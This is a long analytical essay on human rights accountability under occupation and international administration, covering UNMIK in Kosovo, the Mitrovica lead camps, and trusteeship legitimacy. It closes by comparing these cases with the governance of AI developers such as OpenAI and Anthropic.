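The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 protects rights including life, liberty and fair trial. In Article 2 each state promises "to respect and to ensure" these rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the second "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions, and concludes that the Covenant does not protect a foreigner whom American soldiers detain abroad. The drafting history gives this reading some support. Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, proposed the words about territory in 1950 because her government did not want to have to ensure these rights in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

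In its 2004 opinion on the wall, the ICJ accepted that the wording allowed either reading and chose the wider one, reasoning that a human rights treaty should bind a state wherever it exercises jurisdiction. It also cited the practice of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant and had held Uruguay responsible in 1981 after Uruguayan agents kidnapped an exile in Argentina. The judges thought the drafters had only wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights that their home state could not secure there. That explanation does not match Roosevelt's, which was about occupation, and it is the weakest part of the Court's reasoning.

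Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, proposed a middle position in a 2010 memorandum. He thought the territorial limit applied to the duty to "ensure" rights, which can require new laws and institutions, but not to the duty to "respect" them. A state would then have to refrain from torture everywhere but build a full system of courts only at home. This reading accounts for Roosevelt's concern better than the ICJ's explanation. The US government did not adopt Koh's reading, and in 2014 it told the Human Rights Committee that its position had not changed.

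The objection based on the word "and" also affects only one treaty. In 2024 the International Court of Justice observed that the convention against racial discrimination is not expressly limited to a state's own territory, and that several of its articles cover any territory under the state's jurisdiction. The Court had already applied human rights treaties to an army abroad in *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), when it held Uganda responsible for soldiers who killed and tortured Congolese civilians and trained child soldiers.

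### The priority of the law of war

In 2004 Israel made a broader objection, arguing that human rights treaties protect citizens from their own government in peacetime, while humanitarian law protects people in armed conflict. But the treaties provide for war. Article 15 of the European Convention lets states suspend some rights "in time of war", and Article 4 of the Covenant has a similar rule for emergencies. These articles would serve little purpose if the treaties lapsed when fighting began. Israel has relied on Article 4 since 1991 to limit its duties on detention.

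The International Court of Justice has said that some rights belong only to humanitarian law, some only to human rights law, and some to both. Where both apply, the more specific rule usually guides how the other is interpreted. For example, the European Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention, and security internment is not among them, although the Geneva Conventions allow it. In *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court interpreted that list in the light of the Geneva Conventions. By thirteen votes to four, it found that British forces had lawfully captured and screened an Iraqi in 2003.

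Israel's objection therefore has some force on subjects that the law of war regulates closely, such as internment and targeting. It is much weaker on family life or residence, which that law barely regulates. In 2024 the ICJ relied on the Covenant to find that Israel's residence permit policy for Palestinians was discriminatory. Israel could have justified treating Palestinians differently only if it had reasonable and objective grounds and a legitimate public aim. Israel's Supreme Court has assumed, without deciding, that human rights treaties apply in the West Bank, for example in a 2005 case about the wall.

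### Where the European Court draws the line

The European Convention applies by jurisdiction rather than territory, so the European Court has had to decide when a foreigner is within a state's jurisdiction. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), it considered the deaths of six Iraqis in British-occupied Basra in 2003. British soldiers on patrols or raids had shot several of them, and Baha Mousa had died of injuries in a British detention centre. Britain's highest court had accepted in 2007 that the Convention protected Mousa, but not the others.

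The European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention protected all six people who died. Britain had taken on some of a government's powers in Basra, including responsibility for security, and its soldiers were using that authority at the time of the deaths. The court also found that Britain had failed to investigate five of the deaths properly. In some cases the inquiry had stayed within the military chain of command and done little more than take statements from the soldiers involved. The judges required an investigator independent of those soldiers.

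*Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021) limited how far the European Convention on Human Rights applies to fighting abroad. The judges divided the war of August 2008 into five days of active fighting and the period after the ceasefire. By eleven votes to six, they held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people its attacks killed during the fighting, because neither army controlled the area in the "context of chaos". They added that humanitarian law mainly governs such situations. After the ceasefire, Russia did have effective control, so it was responsible for the killings, looting and burning of homes that followed. Russia also had to investigate the deaths from the active fighting.

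Under this limit, a state may owe people fewer rights while bombing their town than after capturing it. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025, the court narrowed the limit without abandoning it. The judges did not regard Russia's invasion as chaos, because Russia had planned it over a long period and intended it to bring Ukrainian territory and people under its control. They held that Russia's jurisdiction extended to people it shelled in areas it had not captured. An unplanned clash between two armies would probably still fall outside the Convention.

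Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022 and does not carry out the court's judgments. Its victims therefore have an independent finding against Russia but have received no payment.

### UNMIK's promise and its immunity

The UN has not joined any human rights treaty, so the people of Kosovo had to rely on what its mission, UNMIK, promised. UNMIK's first regulation required everyone holding public office to observe internationally recognised human rights standards, and a later regulation listed the European Convention and the two UN covenants among them. In June 2000, Bernard Kouchner issued UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/38* (2000), which created an Ombudsperson to investigate complaints. The post went to Marek Antoni Nowicki, a Polish human rights lawyer, who could make recommendations but not binding decisions.

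Seven weeks later, Kouchner signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000), which made UNMIK and the NATO-led force, KFOR, "immune from any legal process". Senior UNMIK officials were immune from the local courts for anything they did in Kosovo, and other staff were immune for their official acts. KFOR's foreign soldiers answered only to the states that had sent them. The immunity was to continue after the missions ended, and Kouchner backdated it to June 1999.

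The regulation allowed exceptions, but the two organisations controlled them. The UN Secretary-General had to waive a staff member's immunity if he thought the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm UNMIK. UNMIK and KFOR were to set up commissions to settle claims for death, injury or property damage, except where the harm came from "operational necessity".

Foreign troops normally get immunity through an agreement with the host government, which can bargain over the terms. According to *International Security Presence in Kosovo and its Human Rights Implications* (2019), KFOR wanted to isolate the government in Belgrade politically, so it did not negotiate an agreement with Yugoslavia. The two organisations that received the immunity therefore wrote its terms themselves.

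In a special report of April 2001, Nowicki found the regulation incompatible with human rights standards. He argued that international organisations have immunity to stop host governments from interfering with their work, and that this reason did not apply to UNMIK because it was itself the government of Kosovo. Democratic states do not exempt themselves from all legal responsibility, and he saw no reason for UNMIK to do so.

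This strong argument leaves out the risk from local courts. In the early years, Kosovo's judges worked under threat, and UNMIK brought in foreign judges because it doubted that local ones would try war crimes and ethnic attacks fairly. An arrest warrant from such a court could have stopped an official from doing his job. That danger justified keeping complaints out of the ordinary courts, but UNMIK could have created an independent tribunal to hear them. Instead, it weakened the existing check with a 2006 regulation that took away the Ombudsperson's power to investigate international institutions, which Human Rights Watch and other organisations criticised.

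### Behrami and Saramati

The European Court might still have reviewed what individual states did in Kosovo. In March 2000, boys playing near Mitrovica found unexploded bomblets from NATO's cluster bombs. One went off, killing twelve-year-old Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother Bekim. Their father sued France, whose troops led KFOR in that area. He said the troops had known about the bomblets. Ruzhdi Saramati sued France and Norway because KFOR's commanders, a Norwegian general and then a French one, had detained him for about six months without a judge's authorisation.

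On 2 May 2007 the court declared both cases inadmissible. It reasoned that UNMIK, a part of the UN, was responsible for clearing unexploded bombs. KFOR was responsible for detention, but the UN Security Council had delegated that power and kept "ultimate authority and control". Both complaints therefore concerned the UN, over which the court had no jurisdiction. The judges also thought that reviewing what states did under such a mandate would interfere with the Council's work for peace.

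The second half of this reasoning is hard to accept, because nobody at UN headquarters in New York decided whether to detain Saramati. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules for states, was then preparing a test that based responsibility on effective control over the particular act. Under that test, responsibility would most obviously fall on KFOR's commanders or their governments. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General reported that the UN's responsibility in Kosovo extended only as far as its effective operational control.

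The European Court moved closer to that view in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011). British forces interned a man in Iraq for more than three years under a Security Council mandate. The judges held that Britain was responsible, because the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. They also presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it clearly says so. They distinguished the Kosovo decision without overruling it.

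Suing the UN directly is no easier. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from national courts and, in return, requires it to offer another way to settle private-law disputes. Courts have upheld the immunity even where the UN offered no such alternative. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld it against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995. In 2016 an American appeals court did the same against Haitians whose relatives had died of cholera, which UN peacekeepers had brought to the country.

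### The lead-contaminated camps in Mitrovica

In June 1999 Albanians attacked the Roma quarter of southern Mitrovica, where about 8,000 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians lived, and burned it down. Most of the inhabitants left Kosovo. Between October 1999 and January 2000, the UN refugee agency, under UNMIK's overall authority, opened three camps in the north for some of those who remained. They stood next to the Trepča mining complex, where heaps of toxic slag filled the air with lead dust. Kouchner said the camps would close within 45 days. Lead damages the brain, kidneys and nerves, and children under six are especially vulnerable.

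UNMIK knew of the danger by the summer of 2000, when blood tests showed alarming levels of lead. It closed Trepča's smelter because of the pollution in August, the same month Kouchner signed the immunity regulation. UNMIK also tested police officers who had been jogging near two of the camps, and sent them home for treatment. The families stayed in the camps, although the first reports had recommended moving them at once.

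In 2004 the World Health Organization tested residents again and found that all children under six had life-threatening levels of lead. Most results were above 65 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the highest level the instruments could measure, whereas doctors recommend treatment at 45. In 2006 UNMIK moved about 400 people to Osterode, a former French barracks close to the old camps, and called the site "lead safer". It also blamed residents for melting down car batteries. That may have added to the exposure, but it does not explain why UNMIK had left them beside the slag.

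Responsibility for the camps passed to Kosovo's authorities in 2008, and about 600 people were still living there in February 2010. UNMIK says the camps were demolished in 2010, while a UN human rights expert considered them to have lasted until 2013. Campaigners estimated that about 80 residents had died by 2009. Nobody carried out autopsies, so it is unknown how many died from lead.

By then the Human Rights Advisory Panel, which UNMIK had set up in 2006, could hear complaints against UNMIK. The Special Representative appointed its three members, all foreign lawyers, on the proposal of the European Court's president. Nowicki later presided over the Panel. Its findings were only advisory, so the Special Representative decided what to do with them. The Panel had no jurisdiction over KFOR.

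In 2008, 138 former and current camp residents complained to the Panel, which declared much of the case admissible in June 2009. That October the Special Representative issued a direction barring the Panel from hearing complaints that could still go through the UN's own claims procedure. The residents had also filed claims there, so the Panel had to drop the case in 2010.

The UN's lawyers rejected those claims in July 2011 because they did not have a "private law character" and amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. The UN does pay people whom its vehicles injure, within limits set by the General Assembly. The lawyers' distinction allows damages for such accidents but not for careless governing, so it excludes many of the most serious harms to people whom the UN governs.

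The Panel then reopened the case and gave its opinion in February 2016. It found that UNMIK had violated the residents' rights under several treaties, including their rights to life, health, and protection from degrading treatment and discrimination. It recommended a public apology and adequate compensation for material and moral damage.

In April 2016 the Special Representative, Zahir Tanin, expressed regret and said he had passed the claims for material damage to headquarters. UNMIK (2016) also described the Panel as "not a tribunal but an advisory body". According to a *New York Times* report that Prishtina Insight cites, Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had his staff draft an apology, but his successor, António Guterres, dropped it on the advice of UN lawyers. In May 2017 Guterres expressed "profound regret" and announced a trust fund for community projects, open to voluntary contributions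 from governments.

UN Peacekeeping said the fund would support projects in health, economic development and infrastructure to benefit the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities more broadly. The fund did not offer compensation to individuals. The UN hoped to raise $5 million, but four months later Pulse reported that it had received nothing. The full sum, divided among the roughly 700 people the UN had placed in the camps by 2001, would have come to about $7,000 each. Human Rights Watch (2017) objected that general services would not directly offset the harm to the victims, and that human rights law required individual compensation.

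In March 2019 the UN's expert on toxic substances, Baskut Tuncak, visited Kosovo and called for individual compensation and a public apology. He also noted that the UN had begun protecting its peacekeepers from lead in 2000, as Euronews (2019) reported. The fund had still received no contributions from member states, according to UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019). Eight years after the Panel's opinion, Civil Rights Defenders' open letter *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* described the fund as "largely unfunded" and the victims as still uncompensated.

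### The immunities drafted for the Board of Peace

In June 2026 the *Guardian* published a leaked four-page draft resolution on immunity for the Board of Peace in Gaza. The draft closely resembles UNMIK's regulation, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump's Gaza Board of Peace plans sweeping legal immunity framework* describes it:

| | UNMIK's regulation of 2000 | The leaked Board of Peace draft |
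|---|---|---|
| Who is immune | UNMIK, KFOR, their staff and KFOR's contractors | Board members, the High Representative's office, Palestinian technocrats, foreign troops and contractors |
| Who can waive immunity | The UN Secretary-General, or national commanders for KFOR | Trump as chairman, with majority support |
| Who handles claims for damage | Commissions that UNMIK and KFOR create | A process that critics say has no external oversight |
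| Use of public property | UNMIK tries to provide premises for KFOR free of charge | The Board may use what it needs without paying |

A Board official denied that there was any "immunity framework of the kind described" and called the reported power of waiver "categorically false". The official said everyone working for the Board would have to follow applicable law. The Board had not published rules that would settle the question, so the draft is evidence only of what someone involved proposed.

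If the Board did adopt it, the immunity would have a weaker basis than UNMIK's. The UN already had immunity under the 1946 convention, whereas the Board is a new body. In Resolution 2803 the Security Council allowed the Board to make arrangements about its staff's privileges and immunities, but arrangements are usually made with another party, and the Board would be writing this one for itself. The Palestinian technocrats would also have immunity from the courts of the society they were administering.

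States that send troops could still be responsible under the human rights treaties they have joined. After *Al-Jedda*, a party to the European Convention would struggle to argue that the UN controlled its soldiers in Gaza, since the Council only authorised the force and left its command to others. But most states outside Europe are not subject to a court that can hear such a claim from abroad. The United States and Israel also do not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee.

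### Judging complaints against oneself

The Panel in Kosovo did what an internal reviewer can reasonably do. Its members, who were independent lawyers, established the facts about the camps and found against UNMIK, which had appointed them. But UNMIK could change the Panel's jurisdiction during a case, and the UN decided whether anyone received money. Prishtina Insight quotes the Panel's members calling the accountability process a "total failure" and a "sham".

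Bosnia's High Representative went further and blocked outside review. In July 2006 the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina held that two officials removed by the High Representative must have an effective remedy, as the European Convention requires. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, then High Representative, responded in March 2007 with an order prohibiting any domestic proceedings to review the office's decisions. In October 2007 the European Court rejected a complaint from 26 dismissed officials because, following *Behrami*, it attributed the dismissals to the UN.

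Administrators have good reasons to want some legal protection. A mission that faced lawsuits over every policy might avoid difficult decisions, and governments might refuse to fund it or send staff. Those concerns justify limits on damages and a special court, perhaps with judges chosen by an outside body. But they do not justify letting the administrator decide whether a claim is admissible or whether to pay it, because it has a financial interest in the answer and claimants cannot vote it out.

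A governing body can therefore investigate complaints against itself, and it often has the best access to the records, but it should not make the final decision. The lead-poisoning case suggests that money for compensation should be set aside before anyone is harmed. UNMIK controlled Kosovo's budget and could have reserved part of its own funding for claims from the start. By 2017 the UN was asking for donations for the victims from governments that had no legal duty to pay and that the victims could not compel.

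## Does acting for the governed make control legitimate?

South Africa told the International Court of Justice that the people of Namibia benefited from its rule. Defenders of Bosnia's High Representatives point to the families who recovered their homes. Both rely on the same argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone holds power over people who did not grant it.
2. That power carries duties to those people.
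3. The holder performs the duties.
4. Therefore the holder rules legitimately.

Legitimacy here means a right to rule, which is more than the ability to make people obey.

Occupation law accepts the first two premises but not the conclusion, because an occupant has the same duties whether or not its presence is lawful. An aggressor that fed everyone, kept the schools open and cut no more timber than the forests grew each year would be fulfilling its duties but would still have no right to be there.

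A defender of the argument can reply that lawyers separated the duties from the right to rule for a practical reason, so that people under an aggressor would keep their protection. The separation does not prove that good government has no moral bearing on the right to rule, so critics must answer the argument on moral as well as legal grounds.

### Rulers as fiduciaries

A fiduciary holds discretionary power over someone else's affairs and must use it on that person's behalf, as a trustee or a child's guardian does. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) argue that a state is the fiduciary of everyone subject to its power, including foreigners. The state owes them equal security under the rule of law because it has assumed powers that individuals cannot resist. In their view, human rights are the norms that follow from this duty, and they protect people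 from domination and from being treated merely as means to someone else's ends.

Consent has no role in creating the relationship. In related work, the two scholars draw on Kant's account of parents, who owe duties to their child because they brought it into the world without its consent.

The theory is attractive partly because hardly any government has the consent of each person it governs. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that a poor peasant who cannot afford to emigrate does not consent to his government by staying, just as a man carried onto a ship asleep does not consent to the captain by staying aboard. If legitimacy required individual consent, the government of France would be as illegitimate as an occupying power. But French voters have an equal share in choosing and dismissing their rulers, which people under occupation lack. Hume's objection therefore defeats the requirement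 of individual consent but not that of collective self-government.

In their later book, *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, Criddle and Fox-Decent make a state's authority to govern depend on its performing its duties, and they apply the same standard to international institutions. As a necessary condition, this helps the governed, because a ruler that persecutes them loses its authority. A foreign administrator needs the stronger claim that performing the duties is sufficient, which the theory supports less well. The most general duty is to establish "a regime of secure and equal freedom", and people whom foreigners govern without a vote do not have equal political freedom. The theory could probably justify a foreign administration only while the administration was working to hand over power.

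Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) also draw on the American jurist Lon Fuller, who thought laws should be public, clear and prospective. Bernard Kouchner's backdated regulations in Kosovo were not prospective, whatever good he meant them to do.

### Justice after war

Fabre (2016), in *Cosmopolitan Peace*, starts from the premise that all human beings have rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life, and that national borders are largely irrelevant to who has these rights. She defends transitional foreign administration after war on this basis. People whose institutions have collapsed need someone to secure their rights, and if borders do not determine those rights, a government cannot be disqualified just because it is foreign.

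But Fabre also holds that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill enemy soldiers. If the same reasoning applies to governing, an aggressor cannot earn a right to rule by ruling well. That rule would be stricter than occupation law, which gives an occupant the same powers whichever side it fought on. It would also be harder to apply, since nearly every occupant claims its cause was just.

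People may still have good reasons to cooperate with a ruler that has no right to rule. Fabre's *Living with the Enemy* (2012) describes how soldiers and civilians under occupation must decide every day whether to treat one another as enemies, as human beings or as both. A doctor who follows an occupant's vaccination rules may be acting rightly because the rules protect children, but her obedience is not evidence that the occupant is legitimate.

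### Trusteeship as a civilising mission

Ralph Wilde made the best-known case against international administration in his 2008 book *International Territorial Administration: How Trusteeship and the Civilizing Mission Never Went Away*. He argues that it has the same justification as colonial trusteeship, in which outsiders judge that a people cannot govern itself properly and then govern it for its own good. In his view, states rejected that justification when they accepted self-determination. In its 1960 declaration on colonial independence, the UN General Assembly stated that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

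On this principle, a people does not have to pass a test before governing itself. UNMIK's policy of "standards before status" was such a test, and so is the Security Council's requirement that the Palestinian Authority complete reforms before it takes over Gaza. Better supervision does not answer Wilde's objection, because trusteeship always included supervision, such as the annual reports that the League of Nations required.

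The objection is weaker where outsiders govern because ownership of a territory is disputed, or to manage a handover, as the UN did in West New Guinea in 1962–63. East Timor is partly such a case. The UN accepted that the East Timorese should become independent and gave up its governing powers within three years, although it underestimated their ability to run the country in the meantime.

Lemay-Hébert (2026), in *Countries under Trust*, disputes the historical comparison, arguing that the mandates and trust territories were hardly international administrations because sovereign decisions stayed in European capitals. This is a real difference, since a UN official has no home treasury to enrich. But Wilde objects to the reason for governing others, which can be the same even if nobody profits.

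Critics can also use the language of trusteeship to restrain a ruler. According to a review on the Carnegie Council website of a book by the political scientist William Bain, Britain challenged King Leopold's rule in the Congo by citing the same international agreements he had used to extract its resources. Leopold lost the Congo in 1908, but it passed to another trustee, Belgium, which ruled it as a colony for 52 years.

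The chapter *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law* argues that fiduciary law helped to finance and administer imperial exploitation. It cites a report by the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša, who investigated guardianship in Oklahoma in the 1920s. County courts there had appointed guardians, most of them white, for Native Americans who owned oil-rich land. One ward was Ledcie Stechi, a seven-year-old Choctaw girl. She lived in poverty on a small allowance from her guardian, a banker, and died in 1923. Many of these guardians enriched themselves even though they had legal duties and judges to supervise them, so duties alone are weak protection against an occupant that no court supervises.

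### When regulating control helps to normalise it

Aeyal Gross, a co-author of the 2005 article "Illegal Occupation", thinks that the law meant to restrain occupiers can make their rule seem acceptable. In *Between Idealism and Realism*, Gross (2017) traces this view to a debate among Israeli human rights groups in 2000. The groups usually challenged particular violations, partly because many people thought international law did not address whether an occupation itself was legal. He thought this approach helped to legitimise Israel's control by treating it as a temporary regime.

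Court rulings can help legitimise an occupation. When judges cancel one measure, they can imply that the rest of the regime is acceptable, and when they uphold a measure, the occupant can cite the ruling. Gross (2017), in *The Writing on the Wall*, warns that occupation law in its current form could legitimise new forms of conquest and colonialism. He proposes a functional approach, which adjusts the law to changing forms of control, and a normative one, which also judges whether the control is acceptable.

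Kontorovich (2017), in *The Necessary Non-Normativity and Temporal Indeterminacy of Occupation Law*, replies that the law of occupation has to avoid such judgments. A good practical reason to agree is that occupants already try to avoid being called occupants, and they would try harder if accepting the label meant admitting to a wrong.

The risk Gross identifies is real, but it does not mean lawyers should stop bringing individual cases. A family whose home the army is about to demolish needs help before anyone decides whether the occupation is legal. The 2024 advisory opinion showed that a court can rule on particular violations and also on the occupation as a whole, since the judges used the violations they found as grounds for holding Israel's presence unlawful.

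### How occupations have turned out

The premise that the holder performs its duties is a factual claim, and outcomes are one way to test it. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 occupations since 1815, leaving out four recent ones whose results were still unclear. He looked for cases after every war in a standard data set and elsewhere in the historical record. Comparing what each occupation achieved with what it cost, he counted seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. In his 2011 book of the same title, which covers 26 cases, he also found failure more common than success.

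An occupation counts as a success in this study if the occupant secured its own interests. The Soviet occupation of North Korea in 1945–48 counts because the country stayed in the communist bloc. The American occupation of Okinawa and the other Ryukyu islands, which lasted 27 years and met mostly passive resistance, also counts. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether occupants served the inhabitants.

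Edelstein found three conditions that favoured success: the inhabitants recognised that they needed help, both sides feared the same outside threat, and the occupant's promise to leave was credible. His list of cases gives these totals:

| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants recognised a need for help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly recognised it | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not recognise it | 1 | 1 | 11 |
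| Shared external threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No such threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal threat | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Highly credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately credible promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise with low credibility | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Every successful occupant in the sample made at least a moderately credible promise to leave. But Edelstein did not recommend fixed deadlines, because an occupant that controls a country can usually ignore its own deadline, and a believable deadline encourages opponents to wait. He preferred a gradual return of power on condition that the inhabitants cooperate, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943. This approach may work well for the occupant, but it is the kind of conditional self-government that Wilde rejects.

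He also doubted that a mandate from an international organisation does much to change how inhabitants regard an occupation. He thought they were pragmatic and would accept an occupation that kept them safe and improved their lives. That offers some support to the trusteeship argument, but people can accept a ruler for these reasons without believing it has a right to rule.

### Kosovo and East Timor compared

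Edelstein excluded UN administrations, so his study cannot show whether international trustees do better. *State-building through neotrusteeship* (Howard 2013) compared the two fullest examples of international trusteeship. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin used "neotrusteeship" in 2004 for arrangements in which foreign states and organisations control much of a weak state's government and economy. They argued that an interested state should lead such efforts because the UN was poorly suited to coordinating them.

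Howard chose Kosovo and East Timor because they were alike in many ways. Both were small, poor territories seeking to secede, both suffered mass violence in 1999, and a non-UN force entered each before a foreign administration took over. Kosovo seemed to have better prospects. By 2013 it had received about $14.2 billion in foreign assistance, compared with $5.3 billion for East Timor, and 92 per cent of its people could read, versus 59 per cent.

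Howard nevertheless judged that East Timor was succeeding and Kosovo failing. East Timor's economy had grown by more than 10 per cent a year for five years, and it had held successful elections in 2012. In Kosovo, unemployment had stayed above 40 per cent for over a decade, and corruption and organised crime were severe. Howard attributed much of the difference to divided authority. The UN was in charge in East Timor under a single Special Representative, whereas in Kosovo it shared responsibility with NATO and European organisations, and there were nine Special Representatives in fourteen years. This counts against Fearon and Laitin's proposal, because the UN did well on its own in East Timor, while Kosovo did badly despite the involvement of interested neighbours.

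Other explanations are at least as plausible. East Timor had oil and gas revenue, and nobody disputed its independence, whereas Serbia and Russia still opposed Kosovo's. Howard acknowledged that two cases cannot separate this many possible causes. The economic result also did not last. By 2023 East Timor's main gas field had stopped producing, and Kosovo's output per person was several times higher. The political result lasted better, and in 2024 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil and political rights, classed East Timor as free and Kosovo as partly free.

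Lemay-Hébert argues that in both territories the UN won over some local leaders but marginalised most of the population, and lost legitimacy as a result. His account is compatible with Howard's if a mission can build institutions while losing the trust of the people it governs.

### Why trustees may not build capable states

Lake and Fariss, in *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014), matched countries under trusteeship with similar countries that had none, and measured state capacity by the public services each provided. They found no evidence that trusteeship led to greater capacity or better services.

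Their explanation is that trustees and local politicians have interests of their own. States that will pay to govern another country usually want something there, so they favour local leaders whose views are close to theirs over leaders with wider support. Those leaders then depend on the trustee and have less reason to build services for everyone. Edelstein's article includes an example from the occupation of Haiti. Smedley Butler, an American marine officer, described an election in which nobody liked the official candidate. The organisers found 400 people willing to vote for him, announced the poll five minutes before it opened and closed it once they had voted.

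In *External Actors State Building and Service Provision*, the introduction to the collection that included Lake and Fariss's study, Krasner and Risse (2014) argued that outsiders' success depends on their legitimacy, the complexity of the task, and adequate resources and institutions. If they are right, a trustee needs some legitimacy before it can perform well, so later performance cannot be its only source of legitimacy.

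*Whose Brother's Keeper?* accordingly proposes three advance conditions for trusteeship: the local population consents, many states approve and take part, and local institutions cannot govern effectively. It concludes that the Palestinian territories do not meet these conditions. Requiring consent concedes much of Wilde's objection, because the right to rule then comes at least partly from the governed.

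### What a few unlike cases can show

The results of the three studies cannot be combined, because each study measures something different. Edelstein counts gains to the occupant, Howard looks at stability and economic progress, and Lake and Fariss look at public services. The Soviet occupation of North Korea, for example, could be a success by Edelstein's measure and still a disaster for the people who lived there.

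Six of the eight occupations in Edelstein's sample that began between 1943 and 1945 also succeeded, but only one of the other sixteen did, that of France after Napoleon. The shared external threat was the Soviet Union in nearly every case, so one cannot use the sample to separate the effect of a threat from the effects of American money and of existing industry in Germany and Japan. Edelstein judged success and credibility himself, knowing how each occupation had ended, and he accepts that success can make an occupier's promises look more believable.

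Matching addresses the problem that trustees often go to countries already in ruins, but it can only match countries on things researchers have measured. With so few trusteeships, a moderate benefit could also go undetected. Lake and Fariss's result is therefore better evidence against large, reliable benefits than against any benefit.

Together the studies make it hard to claim that trustees reliably build capable states, since Kosovo received enormous resources and the matched comparison found no general gain. They do not show that trusteeship always fails, and they do not directly measure whether the inhabitants saw their rulers as legitimate. Edelstein comes closest by judging whether people saw a need for the occupation, but he relied on historical accounts, and most of the occupants had never asked the inhabitants.

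## What the comparison implies for an AI steward

Some AI developers say they are building advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, which includes billions of people who did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. No company or state is an AI steward in the full sense yet, because none has decisive control over the technology. Several companies compete for the lead, and a government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by applying export controls. According to Fortune (2026), it then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available again. But some developers already claim, as a steward would, that they can hold this power for other people.

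### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It promised to use any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The Charter was still on the company's website in August 2026.

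That April, OpenAI's chief executive published a different set of commitments, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept the mission of benefiting all of humanity but left out the sentence about fiduciary duty and the promise to help a rival. He wrote that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He also expected OpenAI's positions to change and promised to be open about when and why they did. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all language about safety from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. OpenAI wrote its own terms and can change them, unlike a private trustee, who cannot rewrite the will that appointed him.

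The company does have a body above it, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors are independent, and the eighth is Altman, who therefore helps to oversee the company he runs. Opponents of the restructuring argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founders had given the original nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. They appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce the duties of charities, and both allowed the restructuring in October 2025 with conditions. That was a real outside check, although the voters of two American states elect the officials who carried it out.

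Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since 2023 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has held its own class of Anthropic shares. Its five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, use these shares to elect and remove some of the directors, and were to elect a majority within four years (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Anthropic's board chose the original trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. In January 2026 the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

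Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people, so it has no beneficiary who, like the nephew, can take the trustees to court. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic defends the amendment clause as a safeguard for an experiment, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains power. That is sensible for an untested institution. But a trust that others can amend is vulnerable in a serious dispute, as Kosovo's complaints panel was when UNMIK changed its jurisdiction in the middle of a case.

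### The oversight they accepted in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and offered outside evaluators permanent access to his company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that they should be able to check whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents, and examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend during training. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

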